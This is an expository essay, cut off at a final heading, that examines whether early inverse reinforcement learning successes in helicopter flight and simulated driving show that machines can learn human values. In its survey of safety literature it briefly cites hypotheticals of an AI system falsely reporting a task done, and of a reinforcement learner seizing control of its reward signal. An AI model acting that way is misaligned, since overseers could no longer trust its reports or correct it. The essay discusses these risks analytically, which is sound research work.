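# Robotics and driving successes of inverse reinforcement learning as evidence that machines can learn human values

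## What inverse reinforcement learning does, and what learning human values would require

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm takes a record of what a person did, assumes that the behaviour served some aim, and infers a numerical description of that aim. Between 2004 and 2010, researchers used IRL and closely related methods to drive a simulated car, fly a model helicopter through aerobatics, steer vehicles over rough ground and predict the routes of taxi drivers. Writers on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI systems, later took up the same idea for the much larger task of teaching machines what humans value. How far the early results show that machines can do this depends on what the algorithms inferred in each case and what the engineers had specified in advance.

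### The model of a task

A commuter driving to work can take the ring road or go through the town centre. Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process, a model made of states, actions, the chances of moving between states, and a reward function. A state is a situation, such as the car's position and the traffic around it. An action is something the driver can do there, such as turning or carrying on. The chances of moving between states account for what the driver does not control, such as whether the next light is red. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

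The reward function assigns each situation or action a number for how desirable it is. A cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state; "at the junction, take the ring road" is part of one. The horizon is the period over which rewards are added up, here about half an hour. Over a horizon of a year, the same driver would also have to weigh fuel bills, wear on the car and perhaps whether to move house. Many versions of the model also include a discount factor, γ, which makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total.

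Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches, usually by trial and error, for a policy that scores well. For some tasks the reward is easy to write down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of chess, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Driving to work has no such scoring rule. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) therefore starts with demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions produced by a person doing the task. Taking the rest of the model as given, it looks for a reward function that would make the recorded behaviour optimal or nearly optimal.

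### Origins, and two neighbouring methods

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). As Adams, Cody and Beling (2022) explain in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, the task is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information reaching it, and a model of its environment. The abstract contained no algorithm, but Ng and Russell (2000) supplied three in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two require the agent's entire policy, and the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories, which is closer to what a researcher would have in practice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace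 the underlying question to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on optimal control and to economists who, from the 1970s, tried to infer people's preferences from their choices.

IRL differs from behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, which links each recorded state directly to the action the person took there. Stanford's course notes *Imitation Learning* give the example of driving across a city. A cloned driver may memorise that it should turn right at a certain intersection, but it can't use that at an intersection the expert never visited. A driver that had learned that the expert prefers roads without stop signs could still choose a route. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If the council closes a bridge, for example, the commuter's old policy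 is out of date, but she presumably still wants the same things from the journey.

Apprenticeship learning is the broader problem of learning to perform a task from an expert's demonstrations, with or without inferring a reward function. Adams and colleagues distinguish it from IRL, whose goal is to recover the reward function itself. The goal of apprenticeship learning is a policy, and inferring a reward may be a step towards it. This matters for reading the robotics literature because a reward inferred only as a step towards a driving policy only has to be good enough to produce the driving.

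### The reward as a weighted sum

In principle a reward function could hold a separate number for every state, but a road network with traffic on it has far too many states for that. Ng and Russell's method for large problems, and most of the early work after it, uses a weighted sum instead:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

Each φ is a feature, a measured property of the situation, and each w is a reward weight that sets how much the feature counts. Suppose the commuter's journey has two features, minutes on the road and the number of red lights. Its total reward is w₁ times the minutes plus w₂ times the number of lights, and both weights will normally be negative.

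The engineer supplies the features φ, decides what counts as a state or an action, sets the horizon, usually provides or estimates the chances of moving between states, and assumes that the demonstrator is good at the task. The algorithm learns only the weights w from the data.

Dividing the work this way was sensible. Abbeel and Ng's encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists what a good driver has to balance: speed, following distance, lane preference, frequency of lane changes, and distance from the curb. Engineers can write that list without much trouble, but they struggle to specify the exact trade-off among its items. They often spend a great deal of effort adjusting the weight on each item until the resulting behaviour looks right, and IRL takes over that adjustment.

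However, it cannot add a missing feature to the list. Suppose the commuter takes the ring road because it passes her son's school. If the only features are minutes and traffic lights, an algorithm will attribute her choice to a dislike of red lights, and more weeks of identical trips will not correct the error.

### Why the answer is ambiguous

Even with the right features, behaviour does not determine the weights. Suppose the ring road takes 20 minutes and has 2 red lights, while the town route takes 15 minutes and has 10. The commuter takes the ring road every day. The table shows the total reward of each route under four sets of weights, on an ordinary day and on a day when roadworks lengthen the ring road trip to 30 minutes.

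| Weight per minute | Weight per light | Ordinary day: ring road | Ordinary day: town | Roadworks: ring road | Roadworks: town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −22 | −25 | −32 | −25 |
| −1 | −2 | −24 | −35 | −34 | −35 |
| +1 | −1 | 18 | 5 | 28 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four sets of weights fit the record. The first two describe a driver who dislikes both delay and red lights, but in different proportions, and they lead to different predictions about what she will do when the roadworks start. The third describes someone who enjoys sitting in the car. Her choices rule out some weights. At −1 per minute and −½ per light, for example, the town route would have the higher score, −20 against −21. If she dislikes delay at all, her record shows only that avoiding one red light is worth at least about 38 seconds to her, and it sets no upper limit.

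The last row is the oddest. With a reward of zero everywhere, both routes score the same, so the ring road is optimal, and so is the town route, and so is driving in circles. Ng and Russell called the general problem degeneracy. For a task with finitely many states, they proved that the observed action, call it a₁, is optimal in every state exactly when

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every alternative action a. Here R lists the reward of each state, P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the chances of moving between states under the two actions, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the discounted total that follows from each state if the person carries on as observed. The condition therefore amounts to a modest requirement, that the observed action should lead on average to prospects at least as good as those of any alternative. Put R = 0 and it holds for any behaviour whatever. Nor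 is zero the only trivial case: Brown, in *Inverse RL and Reward Learning*, adds a reward that is the same constant in every state, along with every positive rescaling of a reward that already fits.

An algorithm therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Ng and Russell's rule limits the size of the rewards and chooses the one under which the observed action beats the next best by the widest margin. For finite problems they added a penalty on large rewards, which tends to leave only a few states with a nonzero reward. They described these rules as heuristics, and the commuter example shows how they can go wrong. If both weights must lie between −1 and 1, the widest margin is 13 points, in the third row, which describes a driver who enjoys delay. An engineer who knows this is wrong can forbid positive weights on minutes, but the rule then returns 0 per minute and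 −1 per light, which describes a driver who doesn't care about time. Observing more journeys with different trade-offs would narrow the range of rewards that fit, but the rule itself adds no information about the driver, and neither do the different rules used in later methods.

### What value learning asks for

Value learning is the proposal that an AI system should learn what humans value instead of being given a fixed objective. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* sets out three principles for this: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it is initially uncertain what those values are, and it can learn about them by observing human choices. IRL is the natural candidate for the third, but Russell did not think its standard form was sufficient. First, a robot that watches its owner make coffee should learn that the owner wants coffee, without coming to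 want coffee itself. Second, an owner who wants to be understood would explain things and answer questions, which standard IRL leaves out. Russell proposed treating the human and the robot as partners in a game where both are scored by the same reward function, which only the human knows.

With or without the partnership, the machine needs a description of what people want that is good enough to act on in situations where nobody has shown it what to do. The commuter's problem had two features and a horizon of half an hour. No engineer has a list of the features human values depend on, and many choices that matter to people play out over decades.

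### Three levels of success

When researchers report that IRL worked, they may mean any of three things. Behaviour matching means doing the demonstrated task as well as the demonstrator, so the car reaches the office as quickly and smoothly as it would with the commuter driving. Behaviour prediction means forecasting what people will do in cases not used for training. A researcher might test this by holding back a month of the commuter's trips and counting how many the model gets right. Reward recovery, which value learning requires, means finding what the demonstrator wants, well enough to act on it in new situations. The exact weights are not essential, since doubling all of them changes no choice, but they must still lead to the right decision when roadworks start or the commuter moves to another city.

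If a learner's trips have the same average minutes and the same average number of lights as the commuter's, both earn the same average total whatever weights are put on minutes and lights. The learner can therefore do as well as the commuter by her own standards without finding out what they are. Abbeel and Ng (2004) built their driving experiments on this fact in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and acknowledged that "we may never recover the expert's reward function". In a 2013 comparison by Piot, Geist and Pietquin, described by Adams and colleagues, estimating the reward even made performance worse when the reward was complicated and the environment stayed fixed. IRL performed better when the reward was simple or the environment changed.

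Prediction is a harder test, but it too can succeed without identifying the right reward. On ordinary days, the first three rows of the table all correctly predict the ring road every time. If the withheld trips resemble the training trips, a high score cannot distinguish between the three. A forecaster may not need a reward at all. Rawat and Rust point out that economists can predict some effects of a policy from past behaviour alone if the policy has varied enough. They give Denmark's tax on new cars as a case where this fails. The tax has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied, so to predict the effect of cutting it, economists had to estimate what car buyers want.

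Cao and colleagues also distinguish between a reward that is enough to imitate people in their current environment and one that can be used to predict their actions in other settings. Adams and colleagues describe the learned reward as independent of the environment's dynamics, which fits the demonstrator's true reward but not every reward consistent with the recorded behavior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a proof that there is no general guarantee a learned reward will transfer to a new environment, even one very close to the original.

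Predicting what people do also differs from recovering what they want, because people do not always do what serves them best. Perhaps the council retimed the lights in the town centre last spring, and the commuter has not noticed that the town route is now better on both counts. A model that predicts she will take the ring road will still be right. But if it treats her habit as a preference, it has what researchers call a misspecification, an error in the assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does. A navigation system that used this model to plan her mornings would keep sending her by the worse route.

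## The written record: what safety writers said the demonstrations showed

A machine can match or predict a person's behaviour without finding out what the person wants, so what the early helicopter and car demonstrations need to have shown depends on why AI safety writers cite them. Some may cite them to prove that an algorithm for inferring rewards exists and works on a real task, and matching behaviour is enough for that. Others may use them to illustrate an abstract idea, which only requires the example to be clear. The most ambitious use is as evidence that the method will extend to human values, on the reasoning that machines have already worked out what pilots and drivers want. That argument requires the machines to have recovered the rewards behind the behaviour. It also requires some reason to think that whatever made this possible in flying and driving will hold in the rest of life.

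None of the papers, essays and interviews discussed below contains the argument that IRL's successes in robotics and driving are evidence that machines can learn human values. Brian Christian, a nonfiction author, comes closest to making it. Most of the other writers support IRL as a research direction but don't describe any robot or car that used it.

### Russell and Saul on the Stanford helicopter

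In 2009 *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, published a paper by Coates, Abbeel and Ng about a helicopter that learned aerobatics from an expert pilot. Russell and Saul introduced it to readers outside robotics in *Technical Perspective* (2009). Most of their commentary explains why inferring a reward suited this problem better than the alternatives.

One alternative was to copy the pilot. Researchers had tried this with a small plane in 1992, training decision trees to map each state to the expert's action. The policies failed as soon as a disturbance put the plane into a state missing from the training data. Russell and Saul found this unsurprising, since such a policy contains no information about how the vehicle works or what the pilot is trying to do. Learning by trial and error was no better, because the helicopter would have crashed far too often early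 on and even the experimenters did not know the reward function.

In Russell and Saul's account, the algorithm used the expert's flights to learn a reward function and a model of how the helicopter responds to its controls. The algorithm learned the numbers in the model, but the engineers fixed the model's structure in advance from general knowledge of helicopter dynamics, which Russell and Saul call crucial. The reward function specified which trajectories were desirable and how heavily to penalise departures from them. After several performances by the expert, it defined a better trajectory than the expert could fly, and the helicopter eventually outperformed the expert.

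When Russell and Saul wrote that the reward function captures "what the pilot is trying to do", they meant a path through the air and the penalties for leaving it. Such a reward does not include why anyone would want to fly a loop, or how much danger to onlookers a loop is worth. They concluded that success on other difficult robotic tasks was "not yet a routine application of off-the-shelf methods", but that apprenticeship learning offered "a plausible template for progress". Their commentary presents the helicopter as proof that the algorithm works and limits its forecast to robotics. It does not mention human values, although Russell had posed the IRL problem eleven years earlier and later became a leading advocate of value learning.

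### Brian Christian and the line from helicopters to language models

Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* surveys research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Wiblin and Harris (2021) published a long interview with him about the book, *#92*. In it, Christian introduced IRL with an example from child psychology. At about 18 months, children who see an adult reaching for a clothes pin that is too far away will pick it up and hand it over. He described IRL as an attempt to give machines a similar ability. Wiblin then asked whether these systems were good at figuring out what someone is maximising.

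Christian replied that it depends on the environment, and described two demonstrations. The first was Abbeel and Ng's work in "a very simplified driving simulator". He said a machine might need examples of an impractical number of traffic situations to copy a driver, but the driver's aims fit into a few lines: don't hit anything, go forward at the speed limit, keep right unless passing. Early experiments of this sort looked promising. The second was the Stanford helicopter, which performed stunts in the real world and could infer what a pilot was attempting even if the pilot couldn't perform it. Christian called this "extremely encouraging".

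The driving example does not adequately answer Wiblin's question. Wiblin had asked about recovering rewards, and a car that drives well shows that a machine can match behaviour. Abbeel and Ng had acknowledged that their method might never find the expert's reward function. The helicopter is a better answer, because it flew the stunt the pilot intended rather than the flawed one the pilot performed. But the intention it recovered was a trajectory. Christian's remark that it learned "just by watching" also leaves out the knowledge of helicopter dynamics that Russell and Saul had stressed.

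Wiblin also asked how excited the field was about IRL as a way of aligning AI with complex values. Christian called it "one of the major thrusts of AI safety research". He said engineers can model a helicopter with a couple of dozen parameters and express the reward for a loop in terms of whether the machine is upside down, climbing or crashing, but it is much harder to put into numbers what people want from a summary of a text. He described a 2017 collaboration that included Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei as "a key link" between the helicopter work and modern alignment research. In that work, a person watched two video clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The program used the answers to infer a reward, trained the robot on it, and showed the person two new clips. After about 900 comparisons, or an hour of the person's time, the robot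 could do backflips and stick the landing.

Christian came closer than the other writers to treating robotics as evidence about human values. He described a single line of research in which each success makes the next one look more attainable. But the successes are less closely linked than this suggests. The backflip program learned from people's judgements of its attempts, not from demonstrations. Its success is therefore little evidence about whether a machine can infer a reward from what people do when they are pursuing their own ends.

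Christian did not draw the strong conclusion either. Wiblin asked whether the same method could teach a machine the general idea of helpfulness, and suspected that it would take an impossible amount of data. Christian agreed, saying he was "not kidding" himself about scaling it up. He imagined asking people to compare two front pages of the *New York Times* from 2030 and pick the happier world. He also worried about systems that learn what people want from what they look at. Someone he knew with an alcohol addiction had noticed that an app was showing them alcohol because they stared at it. Christian found the car and the helicopter heartening, but his use of them is best described as illustration.

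He did give a reason why IRL works for driving: "often our goals are simpler than our actions". In soccer, for example, it is easier to say that the ball should go into the net than to describe the passing and coordination that get it there. It is much less clear that this holds for human values. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) started from the opposite premise, taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that human values cannot be derived from anything simple, and that getting just one dimension wrong, such as respect for freedom, could destroy nearly everything of value in an outcome. If that is right, success on tasks with simple goals is a poor guide to whether machines can learn human values, because the simplicity of the goals is part of what made those tasks learnable.

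### Papers that cite the method but not the machines

Soares wrote his paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of very capable AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents it as the last of six papers setting out the institute's research agenda. For IRL he cites only Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, and he mentions no demonstration. He treats IRL as one example of a "do what I mean" design, in which a system models its operator and acts on the operator's preferences.

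Soares argued that existing versions of IRL "do not capture the full problem". Suppose an operator asks a system to take a friend into hiding. The system could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and use the saved resources to improve the operator's life. An operator who trusts the report may prefer what they see to what they would have seen if the friend were safe. But the operator's preferences are about the friend, and observations alone do not reveal those preferences. Soares still thought further work on IRL might be a good start.

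Soares described one piece of hardware as a warning. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator if it had run on an abstract model of the circuit board with every feature people had thought relevant. Running on the physical board, it instead turned the printed tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. Soares also argued that if designers leave an important dimension of value out of the training data, they will probably leave it out of the tests as well. Similarly, a successful flight cannot show that a system lacks a consideration that never came up in training or testing.

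*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and accompanied an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that nobody can write down human preferences for a powerful system that acts across many domains, since even a literal rendering of a body of law is far beyond current abilities. They also warned that a capable enough system using ordinary reinforcement learning may try to take control of its reward signal. They wrote that IRL "may offer a viable approach", citing Russell's 1998 abstract and Ng and Russell's paper. They then suggested other approaches, including methods that make different assumptions about how people think and methods modelled on how humans acquire ethical values.

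Russell and his co-authors list autonomous vehicles among AI's recent successes, alongside speech recognition and legged locomotion, and do not mention IRL there. Later in the article, they raise an unsolved ethical question about these vehicles: how should one trade off a small probability of injuring a person against the near-certainty of a large material cost? In IRL terms, this is a question about reward weights. They ask how lawyers, ethicists and policymakers should engage the public on it, and do not propose inferring the answer from drivers' behaviour.

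*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the papers behind several of the demonstrations. It calls IRL "certainly relevant to the value alignment problem" and gives Abbeel and Ng's driving paper as one of three references for the field. It also cites Ratliff and colleagues, whose approach other researchers carried over to the off-road vehicle Crusher, and Ziebart and colleagues, who used theirs to predict taxi routes. The paper explains how each algorithm chooses among the rewards that fit the data but does not discuss cars, rough ground or taxis, so the citations establish only that the algorithms exist. It then shows where the standard form of IRL falls short.

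Its main target is an assumption that the authors call "demonstration by expert", which is that the person does the task as well as possible and takes no account of the robot watching. They proved that this can be a bad way to convey one's preferences, using a small example. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. Then a robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. With p paperclips and s staples, the person's reward is

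R = θp + (1 − θ)s

Only the person knows θ, and the robot begins by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert acting alone makes two staples, worth $1.02, because one of each is worth only $1.00. An expert would do this for any θ below 0.5, so the robot estimates θ as the average of those values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth $45.90 to the person. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have concluded that they valued the two equally and made 50 of each, worth $50. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides for a talk, puts the totals for both steps at $46.92 and $51.00. The person therefore gains $4.08 overall by accepting two cents less in the first step.

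Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors also ran an experiment on a simulated grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions and either three or ten features. The robot inferred the reward with Ziebart's algorithm. In the example the paper illustrates, an expert demonstrator went directly to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, which taught the robot where that square was "but little else". A demonstrator who set out to teach visited the two areas of high reward, and the robot inferred a more accurate reward function and acted on it more successfully. Because the researchers had chosen the true rewards, they could measure reward recovery directly, which nobody can do with a real pilot. They also made the problem easier by having another algorithm play the human and by giving the robot the correct list of features at the start.

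*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) still introduces IRL by its purpose, as a way for AI to learn a person's values. It also argues that machines should infer some human values from other values, because human values have a rational structure that simple utility functions hide.

### Russell's reasons for thinking it practical

Russell's essay on provably beneficial AI proposes three principles for machines that learn what people value, but it names no robot or car that learned by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It cites the 1998 abstract and the 2000 paper for IRL. It mentions legged locomotion and autonomous driving as tasks that recent progress had "largely solved", but does so to show how fast AI as a whole is advancing.

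Russell gave two reasons to think his approach could work in practice. First, people have left vast written and filmed records of humans doing things and other humans reacting, and he expected the technology for building models of values from these records to arrive long before superintelligent machines. Second, companies have strong commercial incentives. If one domestic robot cooks the cat for dinner because it doesn't realise that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value, the whole industry will be out of business. Digital assistants that adapt to their owners' complicated preferences would also have an obvious market.

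These are reasons to expect plenty of data and effort. The inference may still fail, because more data of the same kind may leave many reward functions that fit equally well. But the records Russell had in mind are richer than a log of a pilot's movements. A film that shows how bystanders respond to an action contains information about their values that the action alone does not.

Russell acknowledged that people's actions do not always reflect their values, because humans are "irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, and computationally limited". Someone who loses a chess game, for example, was usually still trying to win. People also differ from one another, and some are evil. Russell thought robots would probably need much better cognitive models of humans to learn from non-rational behaviour. The helicopter's designers had a milder version of this problem. Their pilot's errors varied from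 one flight to the next, so they could infer the intended path by combining several flights. Someone who gives in to the same temptation every evening errs in the same direction each time, so averaging over more evenings would not remove the error.

In his slides, Russell added emotional states and preferences that change over time to the list of difficulties. The closing summary lists robots and cars, along with digital assistants, as practical work that researchers should start.

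Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* made the case to general readers. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his argument that nobody can list and correctly weight all the goals, exceptions and caveats a reward function would need. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the last third of the book, gives two of his examples. One is a cricket walking over different terrain, whose gait Russell wanted to explain by finding the reward it served. The other is an assistant that learns whether its owner prefers a window or an aisle seat. The summary mentions no helicopter or driving result, but this is only weak evidence that the book omits them, since summaries leave examples out. It also reports Russell's view that finding people's true preferences will require a better understanding of human psychology.

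### Hadfield-Menell's interviews

Dylan Hadfield-Menell began his research career in robotics before moving to value alignment, but he named no robot or car that had learned by IRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (Perry, 2018), an interview for the Future of Life Institute. He did mention an Uber vehicle that had just killed someone, as an example of a near-term safety problem.

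He said many of the approaches he worked on were "still very far" from being practical, and called inferring preferences "an incredibly difficult inference problem". Taken at face value, IRL does not allow for human irrationality and can lead to wrong conclusions. He also reported from his own research on robot obedience that a system that starts out assuming people care about only a few things becomes overconfident about what they want, and disobeys them more often than it should. Driving experiments that use a short list of features build in this kind of assumption.

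Three years later, in an interview with Filan (2021), he called IRL "basically a type of imitation learning" and said he did not expect imitation to be an effective solution for more advanced systems. He also said that standard IRL leaves no room for deliberate teaching and does not let people describe their goals in language, only show the system how they would like it to talk.

He also said that when he worked on motion planning for robots, his job was to make sure the tests, simulations and experiments generalised and captured what he wanted. A researcher in a laboratory can break some hardware and try again, but in the real world the details often have to be right the first time. In his view, much of AI's progress has come from trained specialists getting better at building the behaviour they want into their systems. Technical accounts usually leave out these specialists, though they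 decide what a system should do and judge whether it has done it.

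## Simulation: learning driving styles on a computer

Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither felt able to write down a reward function for driving well. They looked for a method that would turn a demonstration into a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator, by the demonstrator's own standards. The method did not have to identify those standards.

On a highway, the learner has to match something more general than the teacher's path, because the traffic is different on every drive.

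### Feature expectations

What it matches is a set of totals. For each feature, add up its values over the whole drive, shrink the later ones by the discount factor γ, and average over all the ways the drive might turn out. For a policy π this gives

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the states the car passes through and E stands for the average. Abbeel and Ng called these totals feature expectations. The name is a little misleading, as Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out, because it leaves out the adding up.

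If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the expected total reward of a policy is w·μ(π), so a learner that matched the commuter's average minutes and red lights would do as well as the commuter under any weights. An engineer can estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the recorded demonstrations, without knowing the expert's weights.

### The algorithm

The procedure has four steps:

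1. Measure the expert's totals, pick any policy to start with, and compute its totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. (The weights, taken as a vector, can have a length of at most 1, since otherwise doubling them would always double the margin.)
3. If the margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights, work out its totals, add it to the list and return to step 2.

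Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning. Its only job is to suggest which policy to try next.

A small example shows how little accuracy the weights need. A two-lane road has slow lorries in the right-hand lane. The engineer lists two features: seconds spent in the right lane and seconds spent close behind a lorry. In a typical ten seconds, the expert spends 6 in the right lane and 2 close behind a lorry, then pulls out to overtake. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example ignores discounting and gives a car only three options, with the feature totals in brackets: stay left (0, 0), stay right (10, 10), or overtake as the expert does (6, 2).

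The algorithm starts with the policy of staying left. The expert's lead over that policy is widest when the two weights are in the ratio 6 to 2, so the first guess is that the expert likes both the right lane and tailgating. The best policy under those weights is to stay right, close behind the lorry. The next step is to find the weights that give the expert the widest lead over both policies. These are equal and opposite, say +1 for each second in the right lane and −1 for each second close behind a lorry. Staying left and staying right then both score 0, and overtaking scores 4. Overtaking is now the best policy and its totals match the expert's, so the algorithm stops.

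Suppose the expert's real weights are +1 and −2.5. The learned weight on tailgating is then less than half what it should be, but the learned policy is still as good as the demonstration by the expert's real standards. Both are worth 6 − 5 = 1, because their totals are the same.

The error matters once someone reuses the learned reward elsewhere. On a busier road, overtaking might mean spending 4 seconds close behind a lorry instead of 2. The expert would then stay left, because overtaking scores 6 − 10 = −4 by the real weights. It still scores 6 − 4 = 2 by the learned weights, so a car that planned with them would keep overtaking.

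### The guarantee and its condition

Abbeel and Ng proved that this works in general. Each feature must lie between 0 and 1, and the expert's true reward must be a weighted sum of the listed features, with true weights w* whose sizes add up to no more than 1. If the learner's totals are then within a distance ε of the expert's totals μ_E,

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The gap in reward is at most the length of the true weight vector times the gap in the totals. The learned weights do not appear in this formula. Textbooks still present the method this way. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), for example, replaces the goal of recovering the true reward with that of matching the totals.

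The proof covers how long the algorithm runs and how much it has to see. The number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features, k. To keep the chance of failure below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. The number of states does not appear here, which is a real advantage on a road where traffic can arrange itself in countless ways. The bound is very cautious, however. With 15 features, a 5% chance of failure and a tolerance of 5% of the largest possible total, it asks for about 77,000 demonstrations. The highway experiment used one for each style, so its success is an experimental finding that the theorem did not promise.

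If the true reward includes something outside the list, the learner may fall short of the expert by an amount proportional to the largest error this causes in any state. Abbeel and Ng called this a "graceful degradation of performance". The degradation is graceful if the engineers left out something minor, but the bound allows a very large loss if they left out pedestrians.

The algorithm also produces a list of policies instead of a single one. At least one does nearly as well as the expert, but which one depends on the expert's real weights, which nobody knows. Abbeel and Ng suggested that the designer could look at the policies and pick an acceptable one, or the car could choose a policy at random before each drive, with the odds set so that the average totals match the expert's. A car that chooses at random may never drive like the expert on any single trip. If the only feature is time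 in the right lane, an expert who spends half of every drive there has the same average as a car that picks a lane by coin toss before each drive and stays in it. Many policies can satisfy the matching condition, as *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and the later method of maximum entropy IRL adds a rule for choosing among them.

### The grid world

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a task where they knew the true reward. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 squares into 64 regions of 16 by 16. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward of random size. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of the time it moved at random. One feature per region recorded whether the agent was in it, so the true reward was a weighted sum of the features. The expert followed an optimal policy.

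The researchers compared the algorithm with three simpler ways of copying the expert. One repeated whatever the expert had done in a given square and moved at random in squares the expert had not visited. The other two used a single rule for each region, based on how often the expert had chosen each direction there. The apprenticeship algorithm approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, while the first method needed far more. The two region-based methods never came close, however many demonstrations they were given, because one rule per region is too crude. When the researchers told the apprenticeship algorithm in advance which regions carried a reward, it needed even fewer demonstrations.

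The result supports the case for learning through a reward. Sixty-four numbers are easier to estimate than the right move in each of 16,384 squares. But the researchers scored the best policy on the algorithm's list, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. They measured how close the learner's totals came to the expert's, but did not report how close the learned weights came to the true ones, although this was the only experiment in which they could have checked.

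### Five ways to drive on a highway

The second experiment used a driving simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), faster than everything else on a three-lane highway. It had five actions: steer to one of the three lanes, or drive alongside the road on the left or right. Because it could not slow down, it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash.

Five of the 15 features recorded which lane or verge the car was in. The other ten recorded the distance to the closest car in the same lane, from 7 car lengths in one direction to 2 in the other. A distance of zero meant a collision.

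One of the two researchers drove in the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, producing 1,200 samples per style. "Nice" meant avoiding collisions above all, then preferring the right lane, the middle lane, the left lane and off-road, in that order. "Nasty" meant hitting as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" meant keeping right but leaving the road to avoid cars, and "right lane nasty" meant driving off the road on the right and swerving back to hit cars. In the last style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each demonstration, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection.

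The table gives the percentage of time spent in each situation, first in the demonstration and then under the learned policy, along with the learned weight on collisions.

| Style | Collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right | Collision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0 / 0.01 | 20.3 / 22.9 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7 / 13.3 | 46.7 / 32.0 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | +0.234 |
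| Right lane nice | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | 29.1 / 25.5 | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 70.6 / 73.3 | +0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0 / 5.4 | 100 / 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | +0.009 |

These results are good evidence that the learned policies match their teachers' behaviour. Most of their figures are within a few points of the teachers', and the sign of the collision weight separates the careful drivers from the malicious ones. The largest mismatch is in the nasty style, where the learned policy used the middle lane much less than its teacher. It also hit slightly more cars, so it met that style's stated aim better than its teacher did.

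There was no true reward to score these policies against, so Abbeel and Ng could report only that the algorithm was "qualitatively able to mimic" each style. They also wrote that the learned weights generally made intuitive sense, though their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. That description is fair for the nice style, where the weights rank the lanes in the order the driver had in mind, although the middle lane's weight (0.0078) is only slightly higher than the left lane's (0.0077).

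For the middle-lane style, the learned policy matched the teacher's lane perfectly, and the weight on the middle lane was +0.81. The left lane got −0.28 and the right lane −0.51, but driving off the road got only about −0.01 on either side. Going by these lane weights, a car that found the middle lane closed would leave the road before using either of the other lanes. The demonstration didn't support this, since the teacher never left the middle lane. The weights reflect the mistakes of the algorithm's earlier policies as much as the teacher's preferences. They point from the closest mixture of those policies towards the teacher's behavior, so a large negative weight on the right lane means that those policies had spent too much time there.

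### Good and bad teachers

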